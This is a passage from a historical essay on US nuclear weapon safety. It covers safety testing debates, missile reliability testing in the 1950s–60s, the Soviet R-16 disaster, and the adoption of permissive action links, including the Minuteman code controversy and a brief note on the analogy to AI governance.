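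The concerns of 1990 were real, as new computer simulations had suggested that some warheads were more likely to produce a nuclear yield in an accident than designers had believed. The laboratory heads raised the matter in Congress in February, and that spring the laboratories called for urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. In July the president's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote to Senator Edward Kennedy that the revelations "underscore the importance of testing". A panel under the physicist Sidney Drell reviewed the safety of the stockpile for Congress, and Kennedy and other members asked Kidder how many tests it would take to fix the problems.

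Kidder found that the number of safety tests needed depended mostly on how many old weapons the country kept. The main improvement that required testing was insensitive high explosive (IHE), which is much less likely to detonate in a crash or fire. He assumed six tests for each type of warhead converted to it. Thirteen types due to remain in service past 1995 lacked IHE, so converting them all would take about 80 tests. If the older weapons were retired sooner, only three types, all missile warheads, would be left, and 10 to 20 tests would be enough. He recommended finishing the work by 1996 so that safety would not be an obstacle to a test ban. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, had expected to need tests "for the foreseeable future".

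In September 1991 President Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons and took the bombers off alert. Kidder (1991), in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, then revised his estimate to 11 to 13 tests for all three missile warheads, or three or four if only the land-based Minuteman III received a safer warhead. He also noted that Bush had named a different missile as the only land-based one the country would modernize. Taken literally, that meant Minuteman would get no safer warhead and no tests to develop one, although the administration had defended testing on safety grounds.

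The remaining tests would also have done little to prevent the worst danger, an accidental nuclear explosion. Kidder and the Drell panel both wanted modern electrical safety systems in older warheads, and that work required no nuclear tests. One-point safety did require them, but Kidder thought that yields equivalent to about 20 pounds of high explosive would be enough, which any likely treaty limit would allow. Full-scale tests were chiefly for IHE, whose main benefit is to keep an accident from scattering plutonium. IHE is bulkier than ordinary explosive for the same energy, and the military's 1987 ranking of warhead requirements put nuclear safety first, size and weight second and plutonium dispersal third. To a large extent, the tests would have corrected a shortcoming that the services had accepted to get smaller missile warheads.

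The United States held its last nuclear test in September 1992. The law that began the moratorium allowed up to fifteen tests before October 1996, mainly for safety, but President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and the government conducted none of them. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper from the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group, reports that by 1995 neither the Air Force nor the Navy thought it worthwhile to replace warheads for safety, and that the two responsible departments agreed. Drell himself no longer considered such changes justified. Retirements and better handling had addressed most of his panel's concerns.

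The services may have been concerned about the expense, since a new warhead could also require missile changes and new missile tests. Even so, their lack of interest makes it hard to believe that safety was the main reason for wanting to continue testing in 1990. In the 1950s, by contrast, the laboratories had used their last weeks of testing to work on safety. The argument continued after 1990, and the record of a 1997 hearing on the test ban treaty, U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267*, reprinted the Livermore report of ten years before. All three missile warheads that Kidder had wanted to replace or redesign were still in the stockpile in 2019. That year the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported on a workshop with laboratory and government experts, one of whom said that warhead safety "is not something I lose sleep over".

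## Missile reliability testing in and after the missile race

Test bans stopped nuclear explosions but not missile flights, so engineers could still fire missiles into the ocean with dummy warheads and estimate their reliability from how many arrived. A missile that fails in flight may hurt nobody, but flight records show how much testing a program did before it deployed a weapon, and such numbers are rarely available for safety.

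### Building before testing

In sequential development, engineers build prototypes, test them and settle the design before a factory starts production. Concurrency means doing these steps at the same time. *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968* (Poole, 2013), an official history of American weapons buying, describes it as a gamble. The program saves a great deal of time if the first tests reveal no major faults. Often they did reveal major faults, and the program had to modify everything it had already built.

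The armed services had used concurrency in the Second World War and again during the Korean War, when it led to expensive modifications, delays and some cancelled weapons. The Air Force then used it for its long-range missiles on a scale new to military development, according to a U.S. Space Force history. It built launch sites, installed missiles, trained crews and ran flight tests all at the same time.

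The United States hurried its missile programs mainly because it feared a Soviet lead. According to Neufeld (1990), an Air Force historian, the service's research chief, Trevor Gardner, concluded in 1953 that the Soviet threat mattered more than saving money, partly because of intelligence reports that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, received the Air Force's highest development priority in May 1954. After Sputnik, Americans believed that Soviet designers could field a missile in four or five years, while American designers needed seven or eight. According to Poole, the Soviet programs were often faster because their weapons were of lower quality, but nobody in Washington knew this in 1957.

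The supposed Soviet advantage became known as the missile gap, and Democrats campaigned on it in the 1960 election. Time's *The Missile Gap* (1964) reported that the charge "turned out to be wrong". In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

RAND analysts criticized concurrency in 1958, arguing that it did not account for how uncertain research is. Managers had to fix the size and weight of each component before they had test results, and changing one part later meant changing the parts around it. The Air Force replied that concurrency was cheaper unless a missile failed completely, because each extra year of a large program costs a lot.

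### Half the missiles would arrive

Cleary's *The 6555th*, a history of the Air Force unit that tested missiles at Cape Canaveral, follows the Atlas flights one by one. The first Atlas lost thrust 24 seconds after launch on 11 June 1957, and a safety officer destroyed it. Later flights went better, and in November 1958 a missile flew the full 5,500 nautical miles. But six of the eight missiles launched in the first half of 1959 failed to meet most of their objectives. The failures included the first three D-series missiles, the version the Air Force was about to deploy, which all exploded within three minutes.

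These failures delayed deployment by only 60 days. Two D-series flights succeeded in July and August, and the Air Force accepted the missile on 1 September. Eight days later, a Strategic Air Command crew launched an Atlas for the first time, and the command declared the missile operational. By then, the D series had succeeded in two of its five flights from Cape Canaveral. Even if all five missiles had been identical, that result would be consistent with a true reliability from 5 to 85 percent.

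Poole puts reliability in late 1960 at about 50 percent for Atlas and 66 percent for Titan I, the second intercontinental missile. The Air Force had begun Titan I as insurance in case Atlas failed, and Cleary notes that it had refinements designers had left out of Atlas to save time. The Titan figure must come from test flights, since its first squadron was not due until August 1961. Poole also quotes an October 1960 judgment that no deployed missile was fully reliable and that its chance of being launched was therefore zero.

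The Navy also accepted lower reliability to deploy its missiles sooner. The first Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960 with a reliability below 50 percent. Lockheed, which built them, had let reliability suffer to meet the schedule, and many small faults added up. Poole considers none of the missile's shortcomings critical. That view is defensible because an enemy planning a surprise attack would still have had to plan for half the missiles working. But the defence depends on how urgently the country needed the missiles, and they seemed urgent because of a missile gap that did not exist.

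Air Force generals testified about missile reliability at a House hearing in May 1961. The hearing record, *Missile Procurement, Air Force* (1961), gives the results of 231 launches of Atlas, Titan, Minuteman and the shorter-range Thor. Of these, 159 were complete successes, 34 were partial successes and 38 failed. One congressman thought this was better than earlier forecasts. General Mark Bradley replied that a forecast of 50 percent was still about right for missiles on operational pads. The people who ran the test launches had worked with the missile as it was developed, he said, whereas a deployed missile had a new pad, new equipment and a new crew.

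The Air Force aimed for 90 percent reliability because it thought further improvement would cost too much. General Thomas Gerrity, who managed the missile programs, said a program would go ahead at roughly 70 percent while engineers worked out the remaining problems. The D-series Atlas had not reached even that level at Cape Canaveral when the Air Force accepted it.

### Paying for repairs

Poor workmanship caused some of the missile failures. In January 1960 Kistiakowsky told the National Security Council that all the recent Titan failures were due to human factors such as poor training and inadequate instructions. Late that year, Air Force investigators also blamed insufficient testing and weak quality control. An Atlas had about 40,000 parts, many of them in delicate electronics.

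The Air Force responded with Golden Ram, a year-long effort that found and corrected hundreds of faults in the Atlas and its maintenance procedures. The head of Strategic Air Command, General Thomas Power, warned that the service could not "stand another Golden Ram". The Atlas program director told the House committee that the first squadrons would remain less reliable than the last unless Congress paid for further modifications, and that the money might be better spent on other weapons. The Air Force retired every Atlas between May 1964 and March 1965, so expensive repairs would have been useful for only a few years.

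Minuteman, the solid-fuel missile that replaced Atlas, had to be ready to launch at any moment, so its guidance system had to run continuously. The first version ran for an average of only 600 hours between failures, so technicians had to replace it about fifteen times a year in each missile. The manufacturer, Autonetics, reduced this to about once a year through a second round of development. Poole judges that the second round was well worth the cost and delay.

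### The R-16 disaster

Soviet missile builders also worked under pressure. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the missile forces, wanted a quick first launch of the R-16, a new intercontinental missile. According to Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster*, the chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, reluctantly agreed to deliver the first one to the Baikonur test range in September 1960, although it still had unsolved technical problems. Both men hoped to please the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with a successful launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

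The flight control system had problems during the checks at Baikonur, which ended on 20 October. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reports that crews moved the missile to the pad the next day and fuelled it on 23 October. Everyone not needed for the work should have left before fuelling began. Nedelin and Yangel ignored the rule and stayed, as did about 150 others.

On 24 October the second-stage engine ignited while people were still working around the missile, and the fuel below it exploded. Nedelin was among the dead. According to The Space Review, estimates range from 60 to 150 deaths because the devastation made an exact count impossible. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

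The R-16 first flew in February 1961, so the program lost only about three months. Another missile accident happened at Baikonur on 24 October 1963, which is a reason to doubt that the range had become safe after the first accident. Russia no longer launches anything from Baikonur on 24 October.

The disaster fits the prediction that a program trying to catch up will take greater risks, but the launch deadline came from the Soviet political calendar. Although Khrushchev would hardly have wanted the missile so badly without the arms race, no American advance made a launch in early November more useful than one in December. A marshal's presence at the pad probably also made it harder for anyone of lower rank to insist on the rules.

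American missiles also exploded on the ground that year, an Atlas in March and a Titan in December. Both explosions destroyed test facilities, but Poole mentions no deaths. Concurrency had led the Americans to deploy missiles that might not work, which is a different failure from letting a crowd stand beside a fuelled missile.

### How many launches are enough?

Military planners had reason to want better tests, because uncertainty about a missile's reliability increased the number they needed for each target. In February 1960 Lieutenant Colonel J. W. Anderson of Strategic Air Command told a symposium of officers and manufacturers that "confidence can be more vital than basic reliability". Anderson (1960), in *What Reliability Means to SAC*, imagined a missile that had succeeded in 40 percent of 20 test firings. Because the sample was small, a cautious planner could assume a true reliability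 of only 25 percent and would then need about ten missiles to be 95 percent sure of destroying a target. If the planner knew that the reliability was exactly 40 percent, six would be enough, so the lack of testing would add about four missiles per target.

A short run of successful launches proves little about a missile's reliability. If the reliability is r, the chance that n launches in a row all succeed is r^n. The usual lower bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5 percent, or 0.05^(1/n). Ten successes without a failure therefore demonstrate a reliability of at least 74 percent, and 20 demonstrate at least 86 percent. Demonstrating 95 percent takes 59. The calculation assumes that the missiles are alike, that the launches are independent and that each test resembles the conditions of use.

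By 1964 the military was applying sampling rules to Minuteman, according to *MINUTEMAN Missile Reliability* (Wheeler, 1964), a secret memo from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When a new missile went on alert, war planners assumed a reliability of 20 percent. They raised this to 40 percent when the missile was ready for its operational tests, and to 60 percent near the end of those tests if the results justified it. After that they used the measured figure.

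The number of test launches depended on statistical theory and the size of the missile force. The planned sample was 25 launches for Minuteman A, the first and less numerous model, and 50 for Minuteman B. The Air Force took missiles from their operational bases, removed the warheads, and launched the missiles from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California.

Crews had attempted to launch 26 Minuteman As by the end of September 1964. Four never left the ground and six failed in flight, so 16 succeeded, or 62 percent. Minuteman B had succeeded in 15 of 23 attempts, or 65 percent, but the planners were still counting on only 40 percent because its tests were not far enough along. This was much more cautious than declaring Atlas operational after a handful of flights.

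The missiles had improved less than the testing. Minuteman A's success rate of 62 percent was close to Titan I's in 1960, and at 95 percent confidence it was consistent with a true reliability between about 40 and 80 percent. The planned sample was also too small to show that the missile met the Air Force's goal. Even 25 successes in a row would have demonstrated a reliability of only 89 percent, and demonstrating 90 percent requires at least 29 successes in a row.

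The Air Force still tests Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970, in much the same way. It picks a missile at random from an operational silo, takes it to Vandenberg, replaces the warhead with instruments and launches it toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. It typically runs three or four of these tests a year. At three a year, 59 successes in a row would take almost twenty years. By then the earliest results might be a poor guide to the current missiles, which would be older and contain replacement parts. Routine testing is therefore better at detecting a gradual decline than at proving very high reliability.

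### The quarrel of 1964

The Minuteman figures were secret when missile reliability became an issue in the 1964 presidential election. Senator Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, said the missiles' actual reliability differed crucially from what the administration had promised. Time reported that he kept making the charge after McNamara publicly rebuked him. He also believed that the country still needed manned bombers, according to a news report that Realtime1960s reposted as *Goldwater Hits McNamara in Detroit*.

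Doubts like Goldwater's had long existed among bomber officers. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command until 1957, had predicted that Atlas would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* (2013) notes that LeMay also ranked missiles last in his funding priorities, which would have given them little chance to gain that experience.

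Wheeler sent his memo on 1 October 1964, a month before the election, after a briefing for President Johnson had raised questions about Minuteman. The memo's figures support part of Goldwater's case, since more than a third of the launch attempts had failed and the goal was 90 percent success. They do not support the idea that the missiles were untested. Neither Goldwater nor McNamara could have used the numbers in public, so voters had to decide which of them to trust.

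More test data might not have settled the argument. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that someone must always judge whether a test is similar enough to war, and that people's interests influence that judgment. Test missiles flew over the Pacific, usually one at a time and after careful preparation, whereas in a war crews would have launched hundreds over the Arctic with little notice. Supporters of bombers could emphasize these differences, while missile officers could reply that the engines and guidance worked the same way in both cases.

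The military knew that its missile tests were not fully realistic. Wheeler conceded that removing the warhead and moving the missile made them less so. Anderson had warned in 1960 that a missile developed in Florida and demonstrated in California might not show how one based in Wyoming would perform. His command did not have permission to launch from its operational sites. In 1974 Congress refused to fund a plan to fire Minuteman missiles from their Montana silos over populated states.

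The United States has launched several missiles with live nuclear warheads, mostly to study the effects of explosions at high altitude. It has tested a strategic missile in full only once, with a crew firing it from its normal launcher and the warhead exploding in the target area. On 6 May 1962, the submarine *Ethan Allen* launched a Polaris in the Pacific, and its warhead exploded near Christmas Island. This was the most realistic test, but a single success demonstrates a reliability of only 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. The test also did not reveal the corrosion that later turned many Polaris warheads into duds.

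### Why testing became more rigorous

The change began before the rivalry eased. The Pentagon's research director appointed a special assistant for reliability in March 1959. Anderson gave his talk eleven months later, and Golden Ram began before American intelligence agencies stopped believing there was a missile gap. Alarm about widely reported launch failures seems to have been enough to start the work.

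A slowdown in production does not explain the change either. The tests Wheeler described took place while Minuteman deployment was near its peak. In 1961 Gerrity had expected to deliver two launchers a day by 1963, and the force did not reach its full size of 1,000 until 1967. High production may even have helped, because a large force of similar missiles leaves enough to use up 50 in tests. Atlas, by contrast, went through three deployed versions in about three years, and a launch of one version was only a rough guide to the next.

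Maturity is a better explanation, although reliability did not improve steadily with time. Minuteman II made its first test flight in September 1964, well into the period of steady competition. Its guidance system used integrated circuits, which were so new that the military had bought every one produced in 1962. By April 1967 the Air Force had 450 Minuteman II launchers in operation, but about 40 percent of the missiles were out of service at any time. The program's director said of the guidance system, "It's sick, and it's been sick for a long time." The repair cost $64 million instead of the estimated $13.7 million, and trouble with another guidance component brought the total extra cost to between $300 million and $400 million.

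Minuteman II shows that a program can deploy an immature missile even when there is no crisis. Poole reports several possible causes, including poor workmanship, overambitious electronics and a contract that treated the required running time as only a goal. The Vietnam War was also drawing experienced managers away from the missile program. Fear of the Soviet Union still had some influence, because the Air Force wanted Minuteman II partly to attack the protected silos it expected the Soviets to build.

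As the missile race eased, programs came under less pressure to deploy missiles before they were ready. The end of the missile gap made little immediate difference, and the first Minuteman missiles entered service in December 1962 with less range and accuracy than the Air Force had specified. By 1965, however, cost had replaced the schedule as the program's main concern, and money problems later delayed Minuteman III by about a year. The Navy's contract for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, rewarded technical performance more than punctuality, whereas Polaris managers had accepted poorer performance to meet their deadline.

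Congress also had time to wait. In 1968 the administration asked for money to convert six submarines to carry Poseidon. Senator Richard Russell objected to rushing ahead with an unproven missile, and Congress paid for two conversions.

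## Permissive action links: locks adopted in a crisis

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents a crew from using a nuclear weapon without a number that someone else holds. The United States began fitting PALs to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. The locks went from a laboratory briefing to the highest national priority in about three years, a period that included the Berlin and Cuban crises. But the officials who wanted them worried at least as much about American allies and American troops as about the Soviet Union, so the case is weaker evidence that an acute race can improve control over weapons than its dates suggest.

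### American weapons, allied crews

In early 1960, after new international agreements and changes to the Atomic Energy Act, the United States began sending nuclear weapons to Europe more widely. Some were for allied units, whose own pilots and missile crews would deliver them in a war. American law barred the president from transferring them in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement that both houses of Congress had approved, according to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*.

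Americans therefore had to keep custody of weapons that allied crews were supposed to fire at a moment's notice. A press account in the National Security Archive's files describes this problem with the Thor missile and the Genie, both of which were going to Britain. The missiles had to be ready for instant use, but British crews could not keep them ready if only Americans could hold the warheads.

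In December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC, toured nuclear sites in Europe and came home alarmed. A committee study, since published by the National Security Archive, expressed "serious doubts" that NATO's alert procedures were consistent with American law. Another document from the Archive shows that the members also complained that the Defense Department had not given them legally required information about these arrangements.

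OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), a repost of the Archive's own commentary, describes the committee's other worries. The committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied fighter-bombers. It also feared that front-line commanders being overrun by a stronger conventional force might fire nuclear weapons on their own decision, and it recommended moving the weapons back. The committee understood the temptation, noting in its study that troops with short-range nuclear weapons had to wait for permission from NATO's supreme commander and could be overrun in the meantime.

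John F. Kennedy became president the next month. According to the National Security Archive, he wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped further deliveries to the allies until plans for locks were under way. Officials wanted to guard against an ally seizing a weapon and against "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The Italian government wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory.

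Kennedy held the weapons back during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, even though they were meant to strengthen NATO against the Soviet Union, because he was not satisfied with how the United States would control them. The halt suggests that governments in an acute race do not always put deployment first.

### From safety switch to lock

The technology for permissive action links came from Sandia's safety work. In 1960 Leon Smith and Donald Cotter gave Harold Agnew of Los Alamos a routine briefing on new safety components. One was for demolition charges, which soldiers placed by hand. An environmental sensing device, which detects the distinctive conditions of a weapon's flight, would not work on charges that never flew. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had instead invented a switch that responded to a coded signal.

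Agnew then went to Europe as the Joint Committee's scientific adviser. By Stevens's account, he realized when he returned that the switch could address the committee's concern about custody. Fred Iklé had suggested locks in his 1958 report, but Agnew had the advantage of knowing about a working device and the politicians who needed one.

Three high-level groups studied the question in 1961 and early 1962. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, led the first, and Earl Partridge, a retired Air Force general, led the second. The Defense Atomic Support Agency, the military's joint agency for nuclear weapons, was responsible for the third. Some of the groups recommended no hardware because their members thought other security measures were enough. Government lawyers received Stern's ideas on custody and control more favorably, calling one of his papers "constructive" in the State Department's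 *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961).

Kennedy asked about the weapons in Europe on 31 August 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. According to the Archive's summary, reproduced by OpEdNews, Partridge found that the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate but that the United States should do more to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, told Kennedy that Partridge's group had not concentrated on security and that the Pentagon should look into it further.

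Air Force units guarding missiles received the first kits in 1961, about seven months after the AEC authorized the money and before the studies were finished. The government had not yet decided which weapons should have locks.

The armed services did get one change, insisting that Sandia's "prescribed action link" be called "permissive" instead. Stevens considers the difference subtle but critical, and a sign of how contentious the arguments between civilians and the military had become. The new name presumably suggested that the lock would let commanders act rather than dictate what they did.

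### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. The order, National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), was based on a review by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Both documents are in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

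1. stopping a single mentally disturbed person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. making a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing measures met the first aim at least partly, and that fully achieving the fourth would require further development. He judged that the available equipment would still deter troops from using the weapons without orders. He then set out five options, with the AEC's time and cost estimates for each.

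| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Cost in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick alert | June 1963 | $2.9 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 |
| III | Option II plus the British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 |
| IV | Option III plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 |
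| V | Option IV plus American systems in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. More than half of its cost, about $13 million, was for weapons that American forces would use themselves. The third option would have been enough if his only concern had been an ally seizing a bomb, so he evidently also wanted to prevent American officers from starting a nuclear war without him. Equal treatment may also have made the locks easier for allies to accept, though Kennedy's order left the political problems for the Defense and State departments to discuss.

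The sum was small for a weapons program. Later problems with Minuteman II's guidance system cost more than ten times as much. Wiesner concluded that the president could decide on policy grounds rather than on cost or technology.

The plan left out one weapon, the Davy Crockett, a short-range missile for front-line troops, because it was too small for the equipment then available. But it might have been close to the fighting, where the Joint Committee thought a desperate commander was most likely to fire without permission.

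### The military's objections

Officers had two practical complaints about the locks. One was that Sandia's hardware was still in development, and installing it in a hurry might make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability.

The other complaint, that a working weapon would be useless if the code did not arrive, was harder to answer. Wiesner accepted that this could be a simple problem or a very complex one, depending on who held the codes. Suppose, using invented figures, that one lock in 1,000 jams and one code message in 20 fails to get through. The locks then account for about 2 percent of the weapons that cannot be used. Better-engineered locks would hardly help, and the officers' real objection would be to depending on a headquarters that an attack might already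 have destroyed.

Wiesner's solution let the government decide how strict to be. Commanders could hold the codes at any level, and in an emergency they could release them to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the existing state of readiness. This made the locks easier to accept, but installing one did not guarantee central control, because an officer who already had the code could use the weapon as freely as before.

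The work then became what Stevens calls a crash program. In March 1963, five months after the Cuban crisis, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it the same kind of status as the most urgent missiles. In a memo that November, Kennedy (1963) approved procedures for setting nuclear safety rules and asked for a summary of how the locks would be used.

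Cotter and Smith went to Europe to help the military devise a system for managing and releasing the codes. Two other Sandia engineers, Kenneth Flynn and Gene Ives, took over when the batteries and chargers in the supporting equipment began causing problems. So the services had some reason to worry about hardware built in a hurry, even if the locks themselves were sound.

Flynn and Ives calmed some of what Stevens describes as extreme resentment. Some officers felt that civilians had forced the locks on them and made a successful mission less likely. Stevens, who had not worked on the first PALs, recalls that retired and serving officers still treated him with scorn years later.

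### How much the rivalry contributed

The United States put nuclear weapons in Europe because NATO expected to need them against Soviet forces. Once it had sold or given missiles and aircraft to its allies, it also felt obliged to supply the warheads. In a record published by the National Security Archive, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric defended the deliveries to a group of senators, and a colleague of his added that the United States had to avoid charges of bad faith. Senator Henry Jackson asked whether the deliveries did not amount to spreading nuclear weapons to more countries.

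The decision to adopt locks owed a lot to the new president, Kennedy, and to a congressional committee that disliked what it had seen. Rivalry with the Soviet Union does not explain it, because President Eisenhower had responded to much the same danger after Sputnik by giving commanders more authority. According to Restricted Data, Alex Wellerstein's blog on nuclear history, Eisenhower authorized several front-line commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons because they might have no time to call Washington if Soviet tanks attacked.

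Kennedy signed NSAM 160, the original decision to adopt the locks, four months before the Cuban missile crisis. Wellerstein links the locks especially to that crisis, which raised fears that a misunderstanding at a low level could escalate. It may explain why the locks received higher priority in March 1963. The Berlin crisis came early enough to have influenced the original decision.

PALs also took attention away from nuclear detonation safety. Delfred Olson's division at Sandia had handled the safety of complete weapon systems. It added a section for PALs, and later in 1963, after the AEC assigned Sandia to develop more advanced locks, Olson turned the whole division toward use control. Stevens does not say that safety suffered, but specialists working on locks were not available to study severe accidents, which designers were still underestimating at the time.

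Sandia tried to keep safety devices and locks separate because they need to release at different times. A safety device should block detonation until as late as possible in a weapon's journey to its target, while a lock has to open as soon as a properly authorized order arrives so that the crew can get ready. Engineers who combined the two in one device would have had to compromise on one of these aims.

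### Better locks and no customer

The crash program used whatever equipment was available, and Wiesner had said that it "leaves something to be desired". His review also recommended research on better locks. Most of that work took place after the crisis years, when Sandia had more people to spare.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American tests in the atmosphere, which freed the Sandia staff who had worked on them. McNamara was meanwhile freeing others by cancelling weapons or stretching out their schedules to save money. Sandia could keep its staff and give them new problems because the Senate's support for the treaty came with four safeguards, one of which required vigorous weapons research. Advanced development normally took 10 to 15 percent of the laboratory's research and development effort, but from 1963 to 1968 it took more than 40 percent, and use control was one of the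 main subjects.

The extra time let Sandia test its ideas more severely. Early on, it had given a prototype lock to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking organization, which tried for about two weeks to defeat it and failed. A Sandia engineer still doubted the lock and eventually defeated it. From July 1963 the laboratory also paid two outside organizations to look for weaknesses in the next generation of designs. Testing was difficult because nobody had written a specification or agreed on the threats and the right responses to them.

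The engineers had finished by the middle of 1965. Stevens writes that the technology was then "shelved to await a customer" and that the design team disbanded. The specialists who had been trying to defeat the team's work moved on to projects outside nuclear weapons.

In 1962 a president wanted locks badly enough to accept unfinished ones. Three years later, in a calmer period, the laboratory had more advanced designs, but nobody was in a hurry to install them. The safeguards that paid for much of the work existed because senators feared falling behind the Soviet Union, so the rivalry still funded research, but it no longer gave anyone a reason to overrule the services.

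### Bombers, Minuteman and submarines

NSAM 160 covered weapons in NATO commands, but not the bombers and long-range missiles that Strategic Air Command kept in the United States, which made up most of the force a president would have used in an all-out war. Its list of naval weapons mentioned only those for attack aircraft on carriers, not the missiles on Polaris submarines.

Locks later became ordinary equipment on bombs for NATO's fighter-bombers. One of these bombs, the B61-5, was also the first weapon with enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), the American design approach of 1972. The crew that loaded it onto an F-4 fighter-bomber entered the PAL code as late as was practical.

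Locks for the Minuteman missile took longer. In August 1963 the Pentagon postponed a decision on them until officials had considered a feasibility report, according to the summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) writes that when he later asked McNamara about the locks, McNamara considered them essential and believed he had personally made sure the missiles received them.

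Bruce Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told McNamara that the locks had been there but everyone knew the combination. Strategic Air Command had set it to eight zeros, and the crews' checklist included confirming that nobody had accidentally dialed in anything else. McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair thought the command worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with an authorized one.

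About ten years later, the Air Force denied the story in a document for Congress, stating that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a popular history site, the Air Force also said that crews had to unlock a missile and then command its launch from two separate control centers, with codes that the centers did not store. Blair called the response misleading at best.

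Blair (2015) responds to the Air Force with the service's own manuals. He quotes a 1973 edition in which the normal setting was all zeros, and points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The first edition to mention an unlock code dates from March 1978. He argues that the Air Force's reply accurately described the procedure after 1977 but did not mention that anything had changed that year.

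The best evidence comes from Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes. It describes a plan to end the control centers' "independent launch capability" by removing the code from them and sending it with the launch order instead. The history does not include the old code, and the Air Force could perhaps defend its denial by arguing that a row of zeros amounted to having no code. But the important part of Blair's claim is that the crews did not need a code from higher authority, and that is true if the code was in the control center before 1977.

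This does not mean one officer could have started a war, because crews worked in pairs and, by the Air Force's account, a launch needed commands from two centers. The protection was people watching one another, which some of the 1961 studies had said would be enough.

Blair has given two explanations for the change. In 2004 he connected it with his campaign, after he left the service, to warn officials that terrorists might seize a launch center. His 2015 explanation, which the command's history supports, is that the Air Force wanted to save money by having fewer crews, who would be on duty more often, and decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. Since a sleeping officer cannot watch a colleague, the missiles needed a real lock. The improvement came during steady competition, but it resulted from an effort to save money on crews.

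Reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) endorsed the broader conclusion that the perceived need to keep weapons ready for use overrode concern for their safety. Minuteman fits this conclusion better than the weapons in Europe do, since Kennedy accepted some loss of readiness there. The difference may be that the weapons in Europe involved foreign governments, legal doubts and an angry congressional committee, while Strategic Air Command's missiles, on American soil under American crews, attracted less outside scrutiny.

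The use of PALs still differs by type of weapon. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, PALs on warheads for land-based and submarine-launched missiles are meant to protect the warheads in storage and transit. Technicians unlock the PALs before fitting the warheads to the missiles, so the PALs are already open on a submarine at sea, and other procedures have to control a launch.

### Telling the Soviet Union

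An unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too, so the US government had a selfish reason to want locks on Soviet weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech, partly hoping that Soviet officials would adopt the idea, but he did not explain how to build one.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied why the United States shared some nuclear safety measures with its rivals and withheld others. His cases, published in 2024, include successes and failures with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he found that the outcome depended mainly on the technology's complexity and the trust between the two sides. Sharing a complex measure takes close technical cooperation, which may expose secrets about each side's weapons.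 Ding applies the same reasoning to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI".

The idea of a lock was easy to share. Knowing that American weapons needed a code would not help a Soviet official use or disable a weapon, and Soviet engineers could develop their own version of the lock. Detailed designs were riskier to share because they could have helped someone defeat the locks and might have revealed how the rest of the weapon worked.

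Ding argues that progress in the technology would have made sharing harder. The first American locks were added to existing weapons. Wiesner wanted later ones built into the electronics of every new weapon, which would make it difficult to explain the lock without also explaining the weapon. Even inside Sandia, Cotter and Smith had told only a few people about the early work because the armed services were so sensitive about it. When Stevens took over the laboratory's weapon safety group in August 1961, he knew little about PALs.

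## Better safety devices and their slow installation, 1966–1991

Sandia reassigned its safety specialists to work on locks in 1963, while bombers on airborne alert were still carrying hydrogen bombs. Accidents became a serious research subject again after the Palomares accident. Between 1968 and 1972, during the period of steady competition, the laboratory developed a method that American designers still use to protect weapons in fires and crashes. The calm years evidently suited research better than installation, since the first weapon with this protection entered service in 1977 and almost half of the stockpile still lacked it in 1990.

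### A complaint inside Sandia

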